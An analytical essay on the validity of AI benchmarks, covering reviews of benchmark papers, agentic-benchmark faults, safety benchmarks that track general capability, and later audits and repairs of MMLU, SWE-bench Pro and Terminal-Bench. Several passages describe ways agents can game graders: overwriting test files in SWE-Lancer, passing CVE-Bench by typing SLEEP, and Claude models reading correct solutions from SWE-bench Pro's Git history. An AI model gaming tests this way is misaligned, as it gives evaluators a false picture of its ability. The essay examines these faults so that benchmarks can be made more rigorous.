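Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what qualities a psychologist should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) lists the four types of validity the committee distinguished: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. To check predictive or concurrent validity, a psychologist gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same people, and calculates the correlation. But no single outcome defines a trait like personality. Construct validity was meant for such traits, and Cronbach and Meehl call it the chief innovation of the committee's report.

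In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues treat construct validity as the overall question and the other types as evidence that bears on it.

| Type | Question | Benchmark example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a test of the construct? | GSM8K's word problems look like school mathematics |
| Content | Do the items cover every important part of the construct? | SWE-bench uses only Python projects, so it covers a small part of software engineering |
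| Predictive | Does the score predict performance outside the test? | Maintainers would have refused about half the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same construct? | Models that do well on MATH should also do well on FrontierMath, a harder mathematics test |
| Discriminant | Do scores agree less with tests of other constructs? | MATH scores should follow FrontierMath scores more closely than history scores |

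Convergent and discriminant validity have to be checked together. If MATH scores had a correlation of 0.9 with FrontierMath scores and 0.4 with scores on a history quiz, the two mathematics tests would seem to share something that the quiz lacks. If both correlations were 0.9, there would be no evidence that the mathematics tests measure mathematics rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks, as Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

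### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. A keyword search kept the 2,189 papers with "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read the titles and abstracts. It discarded papers that did not create a benchmark, that needed audio or video, or that were mainly about something else. This left 522.
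3. Twenty-nine reviewers, each working in their own area of expertise, checked the 522 by hand and kept 445.

The reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions, called a codebook, about each paper. The questions covered what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from, how answers were graded, and what evidence the paper gave that the benchmark worked. One reviewer coded each paper, and another sorted the first reviewer's answers into standard categories.

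The researchers tested the automatic screening by classifying 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. Nine of these belonged in the review, and GPT-4o mini had kept eight of them (89%). With only nine papers, the true rate could be as low as about 52%. Missing papers would distort the review's percentages only if the model tended to discard a particular kind of benchmark.

| What the authors did | Share of papers |
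|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Took some items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Used a language model to generate some items | 31.2% |
| Graded at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
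| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of contested concepts, or about 37% of all the papers. A concept is contested if people disagree about what it means, as they do with "harmlessness". The ability to find a route across a two-dimensional map, by contrast, is easy to define. Measuring a contested concept is not a flaw if researchers state which meaning they chose.

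The reviewers accepted weak evidence of validity, such as a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better than earlier benchmarks did. Even by this standard, 46.6% of papers presented no evidence of validity.

A more reassuring result in the codebook is that reviewers judged the authors' claims to match the scope of their own definition in 96% of cases. If that is right, few authors exaggerated what their benchmark showed. Much of the exaggeration may come later, when other people quote the scores.

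### Eight recommendations, tried on GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist, and applied them to GSM8K as an example.

| Recommendation | Their assessment of GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Clear, but the builders did not measure reading and logic separately |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Arithmetic also affects the score; the builders gave their own model a calculator but did not make it part of the benchmark |
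| Choose representative items | Question writers started from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | No problem, since the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No private questions, and no canary string (a unique line of text that helps developers keep a benchmark out of training data) |
| Use statistics to compare models | Repeated runs, with standard deviations |
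| Analyse the errors | No analysis by the builders, although other groups did one later |
| Justify construct validity | The builders explain how GSM8K differs from earlier sets, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They would want a clearer argument for using GSM8K to make claims about logical reasoning.

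Some of their suggestions are easy to carry out. For example, a model could answer with an expression such as 60/6 + 3 × 5, and the grader could calculate the result. Arithmetic slips would then not lower a score meant to measure reasoning.

The assessment does not mention GSM8K's faulty questions, although Vendrow and colleagues had judged about 9% of a sample to be badly written or wrong. The checklist includes verifying every item, but an assessor who works from a benchmark's paper will see that people checked the questions without learning that they missed some bad ones.

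### How far to trust the review

Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. Bean and colleagues measured the reviewers' agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which sets the agreement expected by chance at 1/k for a question with k possible answers. Kappa averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, which is moderate, but it was much lower on several of the questions behind the main results.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
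|---|---|---|
| Do the claims match the definition's scope? | 92.7% | 0.854 |
| Is there a comparison with people? | 80.5% | 0.610 |
| Is the concept contested? | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| Do the authors give evidence of validity? | 53.7% | 0.305 |
| How realistic is the task? | 31.7% | 0.146 |
| How did the authors choose the items? | 37.8% | 0.122 |
| Do the authors define what they measure? | 53.7% | 0.073 |

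For the bottom row, the two reviewers agreed on 54% of papers, less than the 66% expected if each had answered "yes" at random for 78.2% of them (0.782² + 0.218²). With so few papers, the shortfall could be chance, but the figure of 78.2% clearly depends on who was reading. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the 47.8% and the 53.4%.

For questions that allowed several answers, the researchers also counted two reviewers as agreeing if their choices overlapped by more than 30%. For example, reviewers would count as agreeing if one chose "exams" and "existing benchmarks" and the other chose "exams" and "written by hand". A stricter rule would lower the average kappa.

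Bean and colleagues published no agreement figure for the use of statistics. The 16.0% is still probably more reliable than the figures about definitions, because checking whether a paper has error bars takes less judgement.

The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified and, it appears, GSM8K. It also gives every paper equal weight, regardless of how many groups use its benchmark. Its percentages therefore describe how academics write benchmark papers, and may not describe the benchmarks that companies cite when they release a model.

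The percentages also don't show how misleading any score is. A benchmark with 10,000 sound items and no error bars can be more informative than one with 60 items and careful statistics. Finding out how much a flaw matters requires testing the benchmark itself.

### Grading benchmarks against 46 criteria

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for general-purpose models such as chatbots, against 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. The team drew up the criteria after interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users.

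At least two of the researchers graded each benchmark and agreed on a final score for every criterion. A benchmark got 15 points for meeting the criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its builders mentioned the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers considered an average of 10 reasonably good. The 24 benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but 6.2 for implementation. Only three came with an easy way to reproduce all the results in the original paper. Fourteen (58%) reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty, compared with 84% of the papers in the later, larger review, perhaps because Reuel and colleagues concentrated on well-known benchmarks.

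MMLU scored lowest, with 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. The researchers criticise companies for reporting results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. But these seem to be "usability" scores, which average the marks for implementation, documentation and maintenance and leave out design. They also don't reflect the errors that outsiders found in MMLU, because the researchers considered only information from a benchmark's own developers.

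All the criteria carry equal weight, so commenting the code counts as much as involving subject experts. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this and state that judging construct validity was beyond the scope of their work. Their scores help anyone planning an audit decide whether a benchmark will be easy to run and check, but they are weak evidence about what the benchmark measures.

### An agent that did nothing

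Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for tests of AI agents and then ran experiments to confirm the faults it exposed. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 checks in three groups:

- Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question. The checks cover matters such as broken tools and answers left where the agent can find them.
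- Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if it completed the task.
- Reporting covers what the builders disclose, including known flaws, statistical uncertainty and the scores of trivial agents.

The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

The best-known fault is in τ-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests by looking up and changing records. In the airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed under the rules. The agent is supposed to notice this and leave the records alone. But the grader checks only whether the records changed, so an agent that returns an empty response passes every impossible task. That agent scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built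 on GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (paid software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | 31 points too high |
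| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI grader | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Real websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader accepts a command that never ran | 32.5 points too high |

The KernelBench figure is the most direct of these estimates, because Zhu and colleagues rechecked programs that an AI system had written and that had passed the original tests. The SWE-Lancer figure shows what a cheating agent could achieve, but it is not evidence that any published score was inflated.

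The τ-bench figure of 38% is the most credit that could be undeserved, because a capable agent that reads the rules and correctly refuses an impossible request deserves its mark. The score does not distinguish that agent from one that did nothing. An agent that scores 60% may therefore have solved only 35% of the possible tasks, since up to 38 of its 60 passes in every 100 tasks could be on impossible ones, leaving 22 of the 62 possible ones. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would remove most of the ambiguity.

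The OSWorld figure also looks like a maximum. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%), so the agent's score would rise by 28 points only if it could solve all 13.

Zhu had led the team that built CVE-Bench, so the audit of that benchmark was not an outside one. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause if a guess about its contents is right, and the delay confirms the guess. CVE-Bench's grader checked for this attack by looking for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log. But the command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by typing SLEEP anywhere in its request.

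An agent that takes no actions costs almost nothing to run, and running one exposed a fault in τ-bench that a reader of the paper could easily miss. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders routinely report the score of such an agent, as builders of multiple-choice tests report the score for guessing.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Researchers can test a benchmark's discriminant validity without examining its contents if they have scores from enough models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to test whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. The title refers to presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety.

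They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on a common scale. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models:

capability of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w_b zᵢ_b

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's standardised score on benchmark j, b is the number of benchmarks, and the w's are the weights. This one number accounted for 71% of the variation in the scores. The researchers then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

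| Safety benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Questions for studying how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
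| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, TruthfulQA was as much a test of general capability as most tests designed to measure it. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem, including GPQA, which did well in *BetterBench*.

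The choice of metric can create the problem. A common measure of calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) is the Brier score, where lower is better. For yes-or-no outcomes, it has two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right when it states that confidence. Only the (p − c)² part measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 80% confident and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. The second is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. The first gets 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which looks much better, because it is more accurate. Across the language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The correlation was only 0.20 for a measure based on the calibration part alone.

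A safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. Among children aged five to fifteen, foot size correlates with reading scores because both increase with age, but a reading test still measures reading. The 26 models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred billion, so almost any skill that improves with size would correlate with capability. The result does show that a company cannot cite a higher TruthfulQA score as evidence of special work on honesty, because a larger model would probably have scored higher anyway.

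The count of "around half" also depends on the sign of the correlation. WMDP scores correlate with capability even more strongly than TruthfulQA scores do, but negatively. Ren and colleagues do not count this as a problem, because a company could not improve its WMDP score by building a more capable model. That makes sense for their purpose, but WMDP still has weak discriminant validity because it is largely another test of knowledge.

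The correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.64, so some of the true correlations could be fairly high even where the measured ones are low. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested what a safety score predicts after controlling for models' general ability, as measured by MMLU and GPQA. Models that scored better on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks, also resisted jailbreak prompts better (a correlation of 0.72), but the correlation with a separate measure of misaligned behaviour was only 0.13. AgentHarm therefore seems to measure something beyond capability, though perhaps something narrow, since refusing harmful tasks and resisting jailbreaks are nearly the same skill. The study included only about 20 models, too few to rule out a moderate link with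 misalignment.

Safety benchmarks can also rank the same models in roughly opposite orders. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to score higher on ETHICS and lower on WMDP. A model's "safety score" therefore depends heavily on which test someone chose. Both tests may still be well made, since a model can know a lot about both moral norms and dangerous viruses.

### Separating ability from size

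Kearns, a co-author of *Measuring what Matters*, tried to build the effect of size into the statistics. His master's thesis at Oxford uses the published scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Psychologists analyse such data with a latent factor model:

score on task i = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + … + error

The f's, or factors, are a model's hidden abilities, and each L, called a loading, is how strongly a task depends on one of them. Two tasks that measure the same ability should have high loadings on the same factor, and tasks that measure something else should not. The error term accounts for the quirks of a task, such as an odd answer format.

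When Kearns fitted this model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation. An earlier study had found a similar factor and called it "artificial general ability". Kearns suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, because larger AI models do better at nearly everything. He therefore let each ability depend on the logarithm of a model's size, and transformed the scores to account for their usual S-shaped rise from guessing to near perfection. The dominant factor then split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. These roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and keeping track of several steps.

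Transforming the scores split the general factor before he added size to the model. In a version with the transformed scores and no information about size, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. His results therefore do not support his conclusion that including size revealed the general factor to be an illusion. All three factors still correlated with size after he added it, so the method did not separate ability from size as cleanly as he claims in the thesis.

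Kearns also tested whether his estimates of ability could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. He fitted the prediction to the weakest 80% of results and tested it on the strongest 20%. His method had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). His significance test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although they come from the same tasks. Comparing them task by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still inconclusive. A single task accounts for 70% of the average improvement.

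The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because many models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of one another. The earlier study cut a similar list from 3,862 models to 591 for that reason, but Kearns kept nearly all the models on his.

He derived the factors from the data and named them afterwards, so the thesis can't show whether a particular benchmark measures what its builders intended. A stricter test would take several benchmarks of mathematics and several of something else, specify in advance which ones should share a factor, and check whether they do. This would require only a laptop and scores that are already public.

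## What the audits changed in practice

Finding bad questions in a benchmark doesn't by itself change anything for its users. After the errors are found, the makers may acknowledge them, someone may correct the data, other researchers may adopt the corrected version, users may drop the benchmark, and a decision or scientific conclusion may change. People have dropped some benchmarks before anyone corrected them, and kept using the original versions of others long after corrected ones came out.

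| Benchmark | Outside audits | Makers acknowledged faults | Data corrected | Others adopted the correction | Users dropped it | Decision or conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2023, 2024 | 2023, as 1–2% noise | 2024, by the auditors | By 2026 | Still in use, October 2026 | — |
| Humanity's Last Exam | July 2025 | September 2025 | 2026, by Alibaba | — | Still in use, March 2026 | — |
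| SWE-bench Verified | 2024, 2025 | February 2026 | 2025, extra tests by outsiders | — | OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI recommended Pro |
| SWE-bench Pro | February and May 2026 | 2026 | 2026, by Scale AI and Reflection AI | — | One leaderboard in June 2026, OpenAI in July | The leaderboard's order changed; OpenAI withdrew its advice |
| ScienceAgentBench | April 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026, by its makers | — | — | One study's main finding held |
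| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | By February 2026 | 2026 | By August 2026, by its makers | August 2026 | One leaderboard moved to a new version in September | Two agents swapped places on tasks solved |
| ProgramBench | 2026 | 2026, in part | — | — | — | — |

A dash means no known case. The audits fairly often led to acknowledgements and corrections but rarely changed decisions. Most of the decisions known to have changed were about which benchmark to use next.

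### Who uses the corrected MMLU

Gema and colleagues released their corrections as a separate dataset, MMLU-Redux, so anyone who wants the corrected questions has to choose that version. Several developers now use it. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 86.3% on MMLU-Redux for a small open model from NVIDIA and quote Alibaba's own figure of 93.3% for one of its Qwen models. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used MMLU-Redux in May for the final evaluation of a coding model (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*).

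NVIDIA used an early version of MMLU-Redux, with 3,000 questions from 30 subjects, rather than the later one with 5,700 questions from all 57. A score labelled only "MMLU-Redux" could come from either version. MMLU-Redux marks faulty questions instead of deleting them, so users must decide whether to skip them or grade them against a corrected key. NVIDIA says the set eliminates the original errors but does not say which method the company used. More than 9% of the early version's questions were faulty, so a careless choice could lower a strong model's score by several points.

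MMLU-Redux, the corrected set, gives less precise scores than MMLU because it is smaller. At a score of 86.3%, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points on its 3,000 questions, compared with 0.29 on MMLU's 14,042. That is a good trade for a strong model, but it makes small differences harder to detect. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) used MMLU-Redux to check whether an NVIDIA model had lost knowledge when it learned to handle sound. The model scored 86.4% and its text-only predecessor 86.3%. This is good evidence against a large loss, but a loss of one point could easily have gone unnoticed.

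Other researchers still use the original MMLU, sometimes for good reasons. JetBrains used it to decide whether to train its model to predict the next two pieces of text at once instead of one. In an experimental model, the change raised the MMLU score by 3.57 points, from 37.5% to 41.1%. If both versions matched the answer key equally often on the bad questions, the gain on the other 93.5% was 3.8 points, so the errors lowered the measured gain by only about a quarter of a point. The scoring format mattered much more. When JetBrains scored MMLU in a different format, the same experiment showed a drop of 0.4 points, and correcting the answer key would not have resolved that disagreement.

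*Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, October 2026) reported five small models' scores on the original MMLU. Bochkov ran the questions through the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program that bundles many benchmarks. All five models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and Bochkov warns that such scores are weak evidence of ability. Using MMLU-Redux instead would not have helped, because the models were too weak for any version of the test.

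NVIDIA also reports MMLU-Pro, which is harder than MMLU but doesn't necessarily have fewer faulty questions. Its builders reused MMLU questions, and any faults they missed remain, because adding answer options doesn't fix a question that is unclear or has the wrong answer.

Examples of developers using the corrected Humanity's Last Exam are harder to find. NVIDIA's March report uses 2,158 text-only questions from the original exam, although Alibaba had released its corrected version the month before. NVIDIA also reports that a simpler instruction about how to present the answer raised its model's score by six or seven points, mainly in mathematics. That is nearly as much as Gemini 3 Pro gained when Alibaba corrected the exam. Two companies that agreed on every correct answer could therefore still report quite different scores on the same questions because their instructions differed.

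### Leaving SWE-bench Verified for Pro

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The next day, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, Gabor asked readers not to switch.

NVIDIA continued to report scores on SWE-bench Verified after others stopped using it, with 50.2% in March and 48.2% in July. The March report describes the benchmark's tasks as "verified to be non-problematic by human annotators", although OpenAI had just found serious faults in at least 16% of them. Those faults matter less for a model scoring 50% than for one scoring 80%. Verified may still be useful for comparing versions of a mid-sized model if the versions have seen the same amount of SWE-bench code in training.

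The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation that helped build Humanity's Last Exam, moved to SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that leading models were nearing the maximum scores on earlier benchmarks and that developers were already switching. The post is undated, but the newest OpenAI model it tests is GPT-5.4, so it probably dates from spring 2026.

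CAIS checked the testing set-up carefully. It ran GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's own coding tool and got 54.7%, close to the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. It also found that agents could cheat by looking up the real fix in the project's full history of code changes in Git, which came with each task, or by downloading the fixed code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history, gave the agent a new one with a single entry, blocked GitHub's addresses and shared the repairs. The post doesn't describe any check of the tasks themselves, which Gabor had criticised.

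Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, made a similar choice, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. When the company launched the index in May 2026, more than two months after Gabor's audit became public, one of the three components was SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, a version of SWE-bench Pro.

Pro stayed in that index for about a month. In late May the data company Datacurve released a rival test, DeepSWE, along with an audit that found Claude models reading the correct solution in Pro's Git history, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. CAIS had already fixed this fault in its own copy of Pro, but warned that the official copies in Harbor, the testing software it used, might still have it. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in mid-June because models could game Pro. Datacurve stood to gain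 from faults in Pro, but anyone could check its finding about the Git history by looking in the files.

Replacing the Pro component with DeepSWE changed the order of the leading agents. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. If the three components had equal weight before the change, as they do now, and Codex's other two scores stayed the same, the 11-point rise required a 33-point gain on the replaced component. Codex had scored 31 on Pro, so its DeepSWE score must have been about 64.

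That doesn't establish which ranking was right. Agents that copied solutions had an unfair advantage on Pro, but the two tests also contain different tasks, and GPT-5.5 may be better at the tasks in DeepSWE. Rerunning Pro with the history hidden would have separated the two explanations.

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, it called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models, but did not name another benchmark to use. A commenter on Gabor's post, who reported auditing all of Pro, had also raised the problems on the benchmark's public code repository and got no reply. Scale AI later helped repair or remove 480 tasks, but it is unknown whether the commenter's message had any influence. The repaired version must have come out in July or later, because its results include a model that OpenAI released that month.

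### The tests that replaced Pro

Artificial Analysis soon dropped DeepSWE from its index too. It updated the benchmark in September to run in new environments and grade each solution in isolation, then replaced it in October with FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition. FrontierCode grades code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, the standard that METR had applied to patches from SWE-bench Verified. That standard is closer to what people want from a coding agent, though there is no evidence that METR's work prompted the switch.

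The current version, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 tasks. Cognition has not released them publicly, which makes contamination less likely but also prevents outsiders from auditing them as Gabor did with Pro. Artificial Analysis uses a language model to apply the grading rules, and only people with access could see a fault in those rules. An agent that looks up the original fix scores zero, so the makers have dealt with the problem that got Pro removed from the index. It is harder for outsiders to rule out overly strict or lenient tests like those that led OpenAI to retract its advice.

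By November the index had gone through eight versions in seven months, and none of its three components was a version of SWE-bench. The index moved to Terminal-Bench 2.1 in August, 4.0 in September and 4.1 in November. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as 4.0, but its makers made the graders harder to cheat and corrected those that rejected valid solutions. Artificial Analysis also reworded 127 of the 1,306 grading criteria in the third component, a set of Scale AI questions about code, and published the result. These frequent repairs are a good sign, but they make it difficult to compare one agent's score from May with another's from November.

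### Repairs to scientific benchmarks

ScienceAgentBench is the clearest example of an audit leading to a repair. BenchGuard, a tool built by Tu and colleagues, flagged 12 defective tasks in the benchmark. In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) checked and fixed all 12, and they credit BenchGuard with finding the problems. Several of these researchers had helped build ScienceAgentBench. The audit and the repair both appeared in April 2026.

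Nine of the 12 repairs changed the instructions, and the other three changed the reference program or its stored result. One task asked for drugs in chemical notation while its grader checked for drug names, so the team changed the instruction to ask for names. The instructions for three other tasks now name the right input file. Rewriting an instruction takes little work and doesn't change the grader, but it is a sound repair only if the grader was testing the right thing. A chemist might have preferred to keep the notation and repair the grader.

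The repairs changed scores slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when allowed to debug its own code, rose from 35.3% to 38.2%, a gain of three tasks out of 102. Codex with GPT-5.2 rose from 43.1% to 45.1%, a gain of two tasks.

Moussa and colleagues also tested whether the faults had affected a scientific conclusion. They had built 565 scientific programming tasks and trained Qwen models of four sizes on the models' own successful solutions. They then measured the benefit of this training on both versions of ScienceAgentBench.

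| Model | Gain from training, original benchmark | Gain from training, corrected benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are in average success rate over three runs. Training helped at every model size on both the original and corrected versions, so the main conclusion did not depend on the faulty tasks. One minor result changed. When the 8B model got credit for solving a task in any of its three runs, training added 1.0 point on the original version and subtracted 0.1 on the corrected one. A single task accounts for that difference, so neither figure is good evidence about the 8B model. Readers could see this because the results were reported on both versions, which few other studies have done.

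An audit can also stall after maintainers confirm only some of its findings. Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard on 200 tasks from ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild programs from scratch. It flagged 114 likely faults in 45 tasks, 26 of them serious. The maintainers confirmed some and began sorting through the rest, but had not published their verdicts or a corrected release when the researchers last described the audit. The researchers therefore call these findings preliminary.

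Sometimes a benchmark's users correct it themselves. *ScienceCUA* (2026) describes a corrected version of ScienceBoard, a test for agents that operate scientific software. The researchers revised 37 of its 169 tasks and removed one. Of the revised tasks, 15 had unclear goals or left out a requirement, 12 had errors in the task or the expected answer, and 10 had graders that rejected valid approaches. This 22% fault rate is similar to what auditors found in other agent benchmarks. But the researchers were developing their own agent and reserved the corrected tasks for its final evaluation. Even careful people in that position are more likely to notice a fault when it lowers their agent's score.

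Truong and colleagues have been trying to persuade benchmark developers to fix their benchmarks. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, calls the reaction "mixed" in Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025). Most developers agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to ongoing maintenance. The article overstates the findings by describing a search of thousands of benchmarks that found one in twenty invalid. The study examined thousands of questions from nine benchmarks.

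### Terminal-Bench and continuous maintenance

The 89-task benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows why a single audit may not be enough. Before its release, people and language models reviewed the tasks and tried to cheat the graders, but within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting repair, version 2.1, which changed 28 tasks (31%). Buchanan had helped build the benchmark.

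| Fault | Tasks affected, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| The instruction and the grader disagree | 16 |
| Something outside the benchmark changed after release | 12 |
| Too little memory, time or other resources | 8 |

Some tasks had more than one fault. In one of these, an agent had to speed up a database query, and the grader rejected any solution that changed even one byte of the database file. The repair added this rule to the instruction, which had not mentioned it.

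The 12 tasks in the second row are the strongest argument for continuing upkeep. They relied on software packages, websites or online services that later changed, so they would have passed even a perfect review on the day of release. Within months, 13% of the benchmark had broken in this way. Multiple-choice questions seldom break like this, although a question about current law or medical guidelines can go out of date.

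This kind of fault is also the cheapest to find. Buchanan and colleagues rebuilt each task and reran its reference solution, because if a solution that used to pass now fails, something has changed. Every fault of this kind in Terminal-Bench broke the reference solution, so the check caught them all. Cheaper language models that read the tasks agreed poorly about which ones had this fault, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.41.

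For the other faults, one AI agent gathered the task's files, earlier attempts and public complaints, a second proposed a diagnosis and repair, and a third challenged that proposal. A human maintainer decided which changes to accept. Measured against the final list of 28 repaired tasks, the process had a recall of 71.4% and a precision of 57.1%, which imply that it flagged 35 tasks and was right about 20. The true performance may be worse, because the process had helped choose the repairs it was measured against.

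The team behind Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 benchmarks, tested the process more independently on other benchmarks. They reviewed 34 tasks by hand, including those the process had passed, and confirmed 12 of its 14 flags. They also found faults it had missed that usually take subject knowledge to spot, such as a wrong reference answer in a biology benchmark and a question from Humanity's Last Exam with two plausible answers.

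Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench. The best straight-line fit was

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

so an agent that scored 60% on the old version would typically score 64.5% on the new one. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places. The rank correlation between the versions was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had solved each of them at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterwards. The two weakest agents did slightly worse on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents gained little from them, and some repairs had made lenient graders stricter.

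The researchers also found an effect larger than any change from the repairs, and correcting the tasks would not remove it. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2, a simpler set of tools. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long for each task. Terminus-2 had slowed the model down, causing it to run out of time on some tasks. An audit that checks only instructions, answers and graders would miss this effect.

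### How much credit the audits deserve

A few teams that repaired benchmarks credited an earlier audit. OpenAI named Tao Lin when it introduced SWE-bench Verified, and Moussa and colleagues named BenchGuard. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues report that 11 of the 28 faulty tasks were already on a list from Z.ai, a Chinese AI company that had made its own corrected version of the benchmark, and that five came from public reports and proposed fixes. Two tasks were in both groups, so earlier complaints supplied 14 of the 28, and the new process found the other 14. Z.ai develops leading models, so its list was not an outside audit, but anyone could file a public report.

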